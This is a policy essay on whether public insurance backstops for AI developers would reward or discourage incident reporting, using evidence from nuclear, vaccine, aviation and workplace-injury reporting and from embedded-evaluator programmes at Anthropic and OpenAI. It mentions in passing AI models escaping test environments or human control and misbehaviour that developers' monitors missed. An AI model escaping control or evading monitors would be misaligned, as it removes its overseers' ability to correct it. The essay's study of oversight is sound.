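If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay $0.5 billion and reactor owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than any other. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, add that the operator is strictly liable after a large release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove the operator was careless. Admitting a mistake in a report would therefore add almost nothing to what the operator pays in claims. Ordinary state law covers smaller accidents, but insurers pay those claims.

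If fear of damage claims were the main reason firms keep incidents quiet, American nuclear plants should report nearly everything.

Nuclear plant owners with limited liability still have good reasons to avoid accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the reactor was expected to cost the owner about $1 billion, and the owner also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity. An AI developer would have no reactor to clean up, so limiting its liability could remove more of its reason to be careful.

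Insurance can also make reporting costly. Dubin and Rothwell report that in 1987 insurers could cut a plant's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30% based on its safety performance, including "significant events" and its record with the regulator. On the average premium of $800,000, the range was $640,000 to $1.04 million. Even the largest increase was tiny compared with the $510 million that Dubin and Rothwell assume a year's replacement power would cost.

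They also modelled how the shared payments affect how long a utility takes to install new safety equipment. With a maximum payment of $5 million per reactor, the average wait is 3.81 years. Raising the maximum to $65 million cuts the wait only to 3.58 years, but adding a 30% discount for installing the equipment cuts it to 1.65 years. The results are simulated, using assumed costs and accident rates, but they suggest that linking a firm's payment to its own safety shortens the wait more than raising a flat payment does. This approach is harder to apply to incident reporting. An inspector can see whether a plant has installed a new control-room display, but a discount for having few incidents rewards a plant for not reporting them.

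### What American plants left out

American nuclear plants have two main duties to report technical problems. One covers events, such as the loss of a safety function. The other, known as Part 21, covers defective parts that could cause a substantial safety hazard, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The difference matters because plants have spare equipment. If a badly designed water pump fails while a second pump keeps working, the plant has lost no safety function and may have no event to report. But other plants may have bought the same pump. The law behind Part 21 requires a report in such cases so that those plants can learn of the defect.

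Many plants were not making these reports, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011). The auditors interviewed regulators and plant operators, read event reports and examined control-room logs from three reactors. They found that:

- The operators of at least 28% of the country's reactors did not, as standard practice, report a defect unless it also counted as a reportable event.
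- NRC staff identified 24 event reports from December 2009 to September 2010 that pointed to defects the plants had not reported under Part 21.
- The auditors found 11 more apparent cases in a partly overlapping period. NRC staff agreed with them on five.
- For each failure of a safety-related part that the three plants reported, their logs showed several that fell below the threshold for events.

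The 28% is a share of reactors, not the share of defects that went unreported. The NRC found the 24 cases in documents that the plants themselves had filed, so the plants had disclosed the failures but not filed the report that would have warned others about a bad part. The failures in the control-room logs are more worrying, because the regulator would not normally have received any report of them. But three months of logs from three reactors are not enough to estimate how many such failures went unreported across the industry, and not every failed part has a defect.

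Defect reports fell from more than 40 in 1998 to five or fewer in 2009, according to the auditors' chart. Price-Anderson protected the plants throughout those years, so it can't explain the fall, but it also wasn't enough to prevent it.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General blames the regulator. In 1991 the NRC changed Part 21 to spare plants from reporting the same problem twice. Its explanation of the change suggested that a plant had no further duty under Part 21 once it had decided that something was not a reportable event. Some NRC inspectors read the rule that way. The routine inspection programme did not require them to check defect reporting, and for at least eight years the agency had not fined a plant for failing to report a defect.

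That explanation fits the evidence well, but it doesn't explain the timing of the fall, because the rule changed seven years before the chart begins. The plants seem to have reported only what the rules appeared to require. California's AI law has a similar gap, because most kinds of incident count only once somebody has been hurt.

The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 36100* tells inspectors to verify that plants and their suppliers have a programme for reporting defects. A version existed in 2011, but nothing in the routine inspection programme prompted inspectors to use it.

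Inspections also miss violations. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) analyzes data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections using a statistical model that allows for violations the inspectors missed. Nobody can observe those violations directly, so estimates of their number depend on the model's assumptions, which later researchers have called rather arbitrary.

After Three Mile Island, the industry also began to police itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and passes lessons between them. Trout notes that a mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join INPO. INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the NRC.

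Price-Anderson may partly explain this. Every owner helps to pay for anyone's accident, so each has a reason to want the others' problems found. But the owners also shared a fragile public reputation and a fear of new regulation, which would have given them the same incentive. INPO shares what it learns mainly within the industry, so its success would not necessarily give the public a fuller record. Trout, who favours a similar arrangement for AI, relies on accounts of how INPO works and gives no count of incident reports before and after its creation.

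### Public scrutiny of French plants

French evidence comes closer to measuring what leads plant managers to report problems. One company, EDF, owns all of France's nuclear power stations, and managers at each plant decide whether a problem is significant enough to report to the national safety authority. Since 2006 every area with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission of elected officials, environmental groups, union members and experts. The commission can't fine anyone, but it questions the managers two or three times a year and tells residents what it learns.

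*Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2017) compared these commissions' budgets with incident reports from 2008 to 2015. Budgets ranged from €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. The largest could pay for independent experts as well as meetings and newsletters.

A simple comparison could mislead, because a local government might give more money to a commission that watches a troubled plant. Bizet and colleagues therefore used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts. When revenue differs from the forecast, the commission's budget may change for reasons unrelated to the plant.

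They also had to work out whether extra reports meant more incidents or more candour, so they used automatic reactor shutdowns, which a manager can't hide because the plant's electricity output drops. Suppose a plant has 4 shutdowns every year, but the number of other incidents it reports rises from 20 to 25 after its commission gets more money. The steady number of shutdowns suggests that the plant is about as safe as before and that its managers are reporting more of what happens.

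The real data showed a similar pattern. An extra €2,000 in a commission's annual budget increased compliance with the reporting rules by about 1% but did not significantly improve safety. A later version of the research, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, used records going back to 1978 and also found more compliance with little or no direct effect on safety.

French law capped the operator's liability at about €91 million from 2008 to 2015, and the state owned most of EDF. EDF's managers therefore already had both kinds of backstop, a limit on claims and a probable rescue, yet they still had unreported incidents to disclose when they came under closer scrutiny. Managers who hid incidents also risked a public backlash. Greenpeace activists invaded the Fessenheim plant in 2014 after it emerged that managers had understated an incident.

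The shutdown method cannot show whether managers had been hiding incidents or missing them. Managers who expect awkward questions may search harder for minor faults, which would raise the number of reports even if they disclosed the same share of the incidents they knew about. The extra reports are equally useful to the public in either case.

### Vaccine makers and missing reports

American vaccine makers have stronger protection from lawsuits than nuclear plants do. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people injured by a covered vaccine must first apply to a federal compensation programme, where they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The programme works much like an indemnity funded by vaccine buyers, who pay a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents. People who reject the outcome can still sue on some grounds, but the Supreme Court ruled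 in 2011 that they can't claim the vaccine's design was defective.

The same law requires doctors and manufacturers to report certain illnesses that follow vaccination. Since 1990 the reports have gone to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which also accepts reports from anyone else, including patients. A report doesn't mean that the vaccine caused the illness.

In 2020, Elaine Miller and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated what share of serious reactions is reported to VAERS. They used the rates of two conditions, taken from studies of medical records at large healthcare organisations, to calculate how many cases to expect nationally, then compared these figures with the number of reports.

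| Condition | Vaccines studied | Share of expected cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | 7 | 13% to 76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder | 3 | 12% to 64% |

Even for these conditions, which doctors are unlikely to overlook, up to about seven in eight cases were missing. The estimates are uncertain because such reactions are rare, and small errors in the expected number change the percentage a lot.

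Protection from claims does not seem to explain the pattern. Reports about different vaccines go to the same national system, yet the share of anaphylaxis cases reported varies about sixfold between vaccines. Differences in how closely doctors watch a new vaccine, or how quickly a reaction follows the injection, seem more likely causes. Doctors also have to recognise a possible link and take the time to file a report, and nobody routinely checks their records for unreported cases.

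A comparison with the years before 1986 would not show whether limiting liability changed reporting, because the compensation programme, the duty to report and the new reporting system all arrived within about four years. Any of them could have caused a rise in reports, and the number would probably have changed anyway as doctors gave children more vaccines.

Vaccines are also a less useful comparison for AI because many people outside the manufacturer can report a reaction, including the doctor and the patient's parents. An AI developer may be the only one who knows that a model escaped a test environment.

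### Immunity for pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation is one field where people can report a mistake without expecting punishment for it. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power over their licences, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns.

A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the Federal Aviation Administration learns of it another way. The violation must have been accidental, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must not follow another violation in the previous five years. The reporting scheme does not limit what passengers can claim after a crash.

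Pilots therefore have the most reason to report a mistake when they think somebody has already noticed it, since they otherwise have little need of immunity. So the reports are useful for learning how mistakes happen, but, as NASA warns, their number doesn't show how often mistakes occur.

Denmark is a better comparison because it changed the rules on a known date. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment and publicity. A new law made their reports confidential and protected them from prosecution and discipline, with exceptions such as sabotage and drug or alcohol abuse. It also made it an offence not to report.

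According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's 2003 account, Denmark's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year of the new rules, up from 15 the year before. Many of the new reports probably concerned minor problems that nobody would have reported under the old system. The increase in cases of aircraft coming too close to each other is more telling. Controllers had filed 15 reports of these the year before, and the service recorded between 40 and 50 in the first year.

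Danish airspace is very unlikely to have suddenly become three times as dangerous. If aircraft came too close about as often in both years, controllers had previously reported at most about a third of the cases (15 of 45), and perhaps fewer, because the new records may also have been incomplete. However, one country's first year is a small sample, and enthusiasm for the new system may have raised the number of reports.

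Immunity can't explain the whole increase, because controllers could now also be punished for not reporting. Reports also became confidential, which may have mattered most to controllers who had worried more about newspapers than prosecutors. The Danish figures can't separate these effects, but they show that reporting can rise sharply when an honest report becomes safer than silence, even without new protection from damage claims.

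Since November 2015, aviation workers in the European Union have had to report serious occurrences within 72 hours, and they can report other problems voluntarily. Employers may not punish them for honest mistakes they report, but this protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's, alongside compulsory reports of severe incidents. Such a database suits an engineer who wants to report a mistake without losing their job. It would do less to change how the developer behaves as a company, because lost customers and new rules threaten the company more than fines do.

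### When each injury raises the premium

Employers protected from lawsuits over workplace injuries can still pay more for insurance when injuries are reported. In most American states, an injured worker receives compensation without proving that the employer was careless, and in return usually gives up the right to sue. The employer buys insurance to cover that compensation, and at all but small firms the premium rises or falls with the firm's past claims, which is called experience rating.

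Suppose a $10,000 claim would raise a firm's premiums by $15,000 over the next three years. A manager could avoid the increase by buying a $12,000 machine that prevents the injury, or by quietly paying a clinic $2,000 and persuading the worker not to claim. The second option is cheaper, and the firm's premium is the same either way because it is based on claims.

In a 2002 study of several hundred Quebec firms, Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that firms whose premiums depended more on their own claims did more to improve safety, but also managed and contested claims more aggressively. Contesting a claim discourages workers from filing later claims, though it isn't the same as hiding an injury.

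In 2008, Tahira Probst and two colleagues measured unrecorded injuries by comparing medical claims with the injury logs that employers must keep for the federal workplace safety regulator. They studied 38 contractors with 1,390 employees at a large construction site in the north-western United States. The logs contained 3.11 injuries per 100 workers and omitted another 10.90 per 100 that should have been included, so the contractors had recorded only about 22% of the injuries that qualified.

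At contractors where the general attitude to safety was poor, 81% of recordable injuries were missing from the records, compared with 47% where it was good. This makes the records a poor basis for comparing firms' safety. If a careless firm and a careful one each had 100 recordable injuries, the careless one would log 19 and the careful one 53, so the careless firm would look almost three times as safe.

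Premiums don't explain all of the underreporting. The injuries missing from contractors' logs appeared in the insurance data, so the workers had made medical claims. The project's owner had also arranged the insurance for everyone on the site, which weakened the usual link between a contractor's claims and its own costs. Contractors had another motive to log fewer injuries, since clients often look at injury rates when hiring. AI developers have a similar motive if customers compare their incident records.

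### Which change raises reporting?

There is better evidence that reporting improves with checking, publicity and protection from punishment than with protection from legal claims. The nuclear and vaccine cases show at most that removing the fear of lawsuits is not enough to produce a full record when the rules are vague or nobody looks for missing reports. Liability limits may still have helped, since plants and manufacturers might have reported even less without them.

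More inspection won't necessarily help either. Bizet and colleagues describe the economist Kjetil Telle's randomised trial of environmental rules, in which penalties aimed at particular firms increased self-reporting but more frequent audits did not. Inspectors may need to look specifically for missing reports, which NRC inspectors were not doing in 2011, and the firm has to expect consequences when inspectors find that reports are missing.

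Inspectors' experience may also matter. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to assign less experienced inspectors to plants farther from its regional offices, and that doubling inspectors' experience raised scores in staff emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. They studied safety performance, not reporting, but the differences in inspectors' experience between plants could also help show whether experienced inspectors obtain fuller reports.

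A good test of liability is harder to find. The most an American owner could owe per reactor under the shared layer has risen from $5 million in 1987 to about $158 million. Each owner pays the same whoever causes the accident, so this apparently large cut in protection barely changes what an owner stands to lose by admitting a mistake.

France may offer a better test. In early 2016, just after the period that Bizet and colleagues first studied, the cap on a French operator's liability rose from about €91 million to €700 million. The same company ran the same plants before and after the change, under the same safety authority. If fear of claims discourages reporting, incident reports should have fallen relative to automatic shutdowns, which the plants could not hide. Even this test would be imperfect, because a largely state-owned company may expect the government to help pay claims.

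## What terms would make a public backstop reward full reporting?

A public backstop would reward full reporting if a developer lost its protection for hiding an incident but not for having one. The threat of losing protection works only if outsiders can find hidden incidents and the government would enforce the contract after a disaster. Outsiders have had better access to the leading developers since October 2026, but it's harder to believe that a government would withhold its help. The main proposals for covering AI disasters concentrate on pricing the risk and finding enough money, so most of the terms that would affect reporting still have to be worked out.

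### Three proposals for covering AI disasters

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the state cover disasters too large for any private insurer. Every developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on how likely a disaster is, as estimated in a regular survey of experts that includes the developers.

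Developers would want to give low estimates, so the survey would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. This scoring method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents predict that 20% of them will call a disaster likely, and 30% do. That answer scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, while "unlikely" scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. People tend to expect others to share their views, so those who think the disaster unlikely tend to underestimate how many disagree. If most others answer honestly, each respondent does best by answering honestly too. Trout might also exclude a developer's estimate when calculating that developer's fee.

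The survey collects opinions about risk, and nothing in the fee depends on whether a developer reports its incidents.

Trout's later proposal would legally require a few major developers to buy private insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. It would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. This private insurance could sit underneath a public backstop. Trout lists ways insurers can keep customers careful, such as pricing each customer's risk separately and refusing claims when a customer has broken the policy's terms. Like the owners of American nuclear plants, a mutual's members would want to know about each other's incidents but would have less reason to tell the public.

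The 2026 insurance blueprint by Trout and colleagues combines these pieces in layers, following the nuclear precedent. They point out that a government that commits in advance can ask for conditions in return, such as security measures, transparency or a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models. By contrast, they describe the American backstop for terrorism insurance as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

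| Proposal | Who pays first | How the price is set | What developers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State indemnity | The state | Computing power and surveyed risk | Their own risk estimates |
| Narrow insurance mandate | The specialised insurer, after any share left with the developer | The insurer's view of each developer's risk | Whatever the insurer demands |
| Layered cover | Private insurers, then an industry mutual, then the state | Insurers' assessments, plus any charge by the state | Whatever the state and insurers demand |

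The layered scheme would be the easiest to adapt to incident reporting, because the state could make full reporting a condition of its own layer. But the blueprint discusses catastrophe cover only in a preliminary way and doesn't include such a condition.

### Losing cover for hiding an incident

An indemnity reduces what a developer stands to lose by reporting candidly, but it also gives the developer less reason to look for incidents. Insurers usually discourage carelessness by making the customer bear part of the loss. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay $50 billion faced a $500 billion claim, and the state paid everything above $15 billion. Suppose the developer also has to pay a tenth of the next $100 billion, which raises its maximum loss to $25 billion. As before, a thorough search costs $100 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point, while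 a candid report raises the victims' chance of winning by one percentage point.

| Terms | Most the developer can lose | Value of the search | Cost of a candid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
| Indemnity above $15 billion | $15 billion | $75 million | $150 million |
| The same, with a tenth of the next $100 billion left to the developer | $25 billion | $125 million | $250 million |

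The search is worth its cost again, but a candid report now costs the developer $100 million more. Changing the developer's share of the loss always moves the value of the search and the cost of a candid report in the same direction, so the backstop needs another term to protect candid reporting.

Suppose a developer caught hiding an incident loses its indemnity under the contract. It could then have to pay $50 billion instead of $25 billion. If it has an even chance of losing in court, being caught would cost it an extra $12.5 billion on average. Hiding the incident saves it $250 million, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above 2%.

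With this clause, reporting an incident puts none of a developer's protection at risk, so a more generous backstop gives it more to lose by hiding incidents. Without the clause, a larger rescue can give a developer more reason to hide incidents if politicians might refuse to rescue one with a bad record.

The clause gives a developer less reason to report ordinary incidents, which make up most of a safety record. If a minor escape has a 1% chance of leading to the disaster, the expected cost of being caught afterwards falls from $12.5 billion to $125 million. The legal cost of a candid report falls too, to $2.5 million, but the report might cost the developer another $50 million in lost business. Reporting would then cost less than concealment only if the chance of being caught were above 42%.

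If the contract penalized developers only for hiding incidents they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for incidents. The contract would therefore need to set a minimum standard for searching, such as reviewing every test run and keeping the logs for several years. Trout and colleagues recommend that technical standards for AI agents specify the data investigators would need, so that companies record it.

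Withholding the money would also punish the victims. The state could avoid this by paying them in full and then recovering what it could from the developer. But this would not deter a developer with only $10 billion, because an indemnity that begins at $15 billion never protected it.

### Premiums that don't punish candour

If each reported incident raised the premium, developers would have the same motive to hide incidents as employers whose insurance costs depend on injury claims. Suppose a report adds $20 million a year to a developer's premium for three years, or $60 million in all. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding the incident, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $600 million to make reporting worthwhile.

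A premium based on computing power or on how much customers use the model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the developer reports. But it also doesn't depend on how careful the developer is. Trout makes this criticism of the indemnity fees for American nuclear plants, which were based on a plant's maximum power output and so rewarded operators only for building smaller plants.

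Setting the fee partly by a survey of experts' risk estimates, as Trout suggests, rewards care but could bring back some of the penalty for reporting. The experts would presumably read the incident reports before answering. If the fee reflected each developer's own risk, a developer that reported fully might look more dangerous than one that hid incidents, and pay more.

It would be safer to base premiums on evidence that the developer doesn't control.

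| Premium depends on | Does reporting raise it? | Does it reward care? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or use | No | No |
| Reported incidents | Yes | Yes, but it rewards hiding just as much |
| Tests by outsiders | Not directly | Yes, if the tests predict real accidents |
| Incidents that outsiders find first | No | Somewhat, and it also rewards reporting |

Trout and colleagues favour using test scores in pricing. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured account of what went wrong before settling a major claim. These accounts would provide better information about incidents that lead to claims, but none about near misses.

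### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard argument for leniency towards firms that report their own violations. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the authorities detect one violation in ten. Staying silent then costs a firm $100,000 on average, so a firm saves money by reporting itself if the fine for doing so is $90,000. This barely weakens deterrence, because the expected fine falls only from $100,000 to $90,000. The state also saves the cost of investigating firms that come forward.

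A firm will report an incident only if the total cost of reporting, including lost customers and lawsuits, is $100,000 or less. Even a complete pardon would not be enough to make the developer report if doing so would lose it $50 million of business. The fine for hiding the incident would have to exceed $500 million, which is 500 times California's maximum.

A self-reporting discount is therefore useful only when the penalty for not reporting is very large. Losing a valuable indemnity is one of the few penalties that large, and a government can write that penalty into the contract that grants the indemnity.

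### Who could find a hidden incident?

California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply with its reporting law, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of employees' reports, but it will be anonymised, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

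*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, and recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a legal safe harbour. Combining the two kinds of reporting would be especially useful under a backstop, because the developer, which has the most to hide, would have to report, and voluntary reports from users, employees and victims would make hidden incidents more likely to come out.

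Evaluators working inside the company could find more. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

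An early example suggests that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

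OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors" on tighter terms: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce gets six weeks and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

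| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

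Mowshowitz (2026) reports the terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Many AI safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit for incident reporting. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An assessor that found a similar problem in an unreleased model might have to keep it from the public.

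OpenAI may also be able to delay findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September would give developers time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay makes sense when attackers could use a report to exploit a fault, but it could also let a developer wait for a quieter week to publish.

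A state that insured developers could solve much of this by requiring assessors to send it their full findings immediately, with a redacted version for the public later. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement, in which Transluce will give its complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers but, unlike the state, would not pay for a disaster.

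METR's work at OpenAI could supply the second list of incidents that outsiders lack. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Comparing METR's findings with OpenAI's would give an estimate of how many incidents both missed, but only for that one run.

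### Would the terms survive a disaster?

Nobody knows what catastrophe cover should cost. If the state would pay $485 billion after a disaster, a fair yearly premium is $485 million when the annual chance of one is 0.1% and $4.85 billion when it is 1%. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. Mispricing would cost taxpayers money and could encourage recklessness, but it would do less damage to the reporting terms, because a developer's loss from hiding an incident depends on the cover's value, not the premium it paid.

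Concealment is also hard to prove. An incident that appears in a developer's log but not in its reports is fairly clear evidence, but a developer that downgraded an incident can claim an honest mistake, and one whose investigators gave bad news only by phone may leave no evidence at all. Cancelling cover for honest mistakes would be unfair to the developers that search hardest for incidents, since they have the most to misjudge. The contract could instead require developers to log every alarm with its date, including alarms that staff dismissed, and treat a missing entry as a breach whatever the reason.

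The penalty could also turn out to be smaller, because a court might hesitate to impose a $25 billion loss over one missing report and the developer would fight it. In the disaster example, if the developer lost only a tenth of its protection, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 20%, instead of 2%, for reporting to be cheaper than staying silent.

The hardest objection to answer is charity hazard, which here means that the government may pay even when the contract doesn't require it to. If a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the state would protect it even after a cover-up, its expected loss from the threat of losing the backstop is only a fifth of what it would be if the threat were certain. The threat is more believable if only shareholders bear the penalty, while the government pays the victims and keeps the developer's systems running under new owners. But if the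 state owned 5% of the developer, as OpenAI executives have reportedly suggested, it would bear part of the penalty itself.
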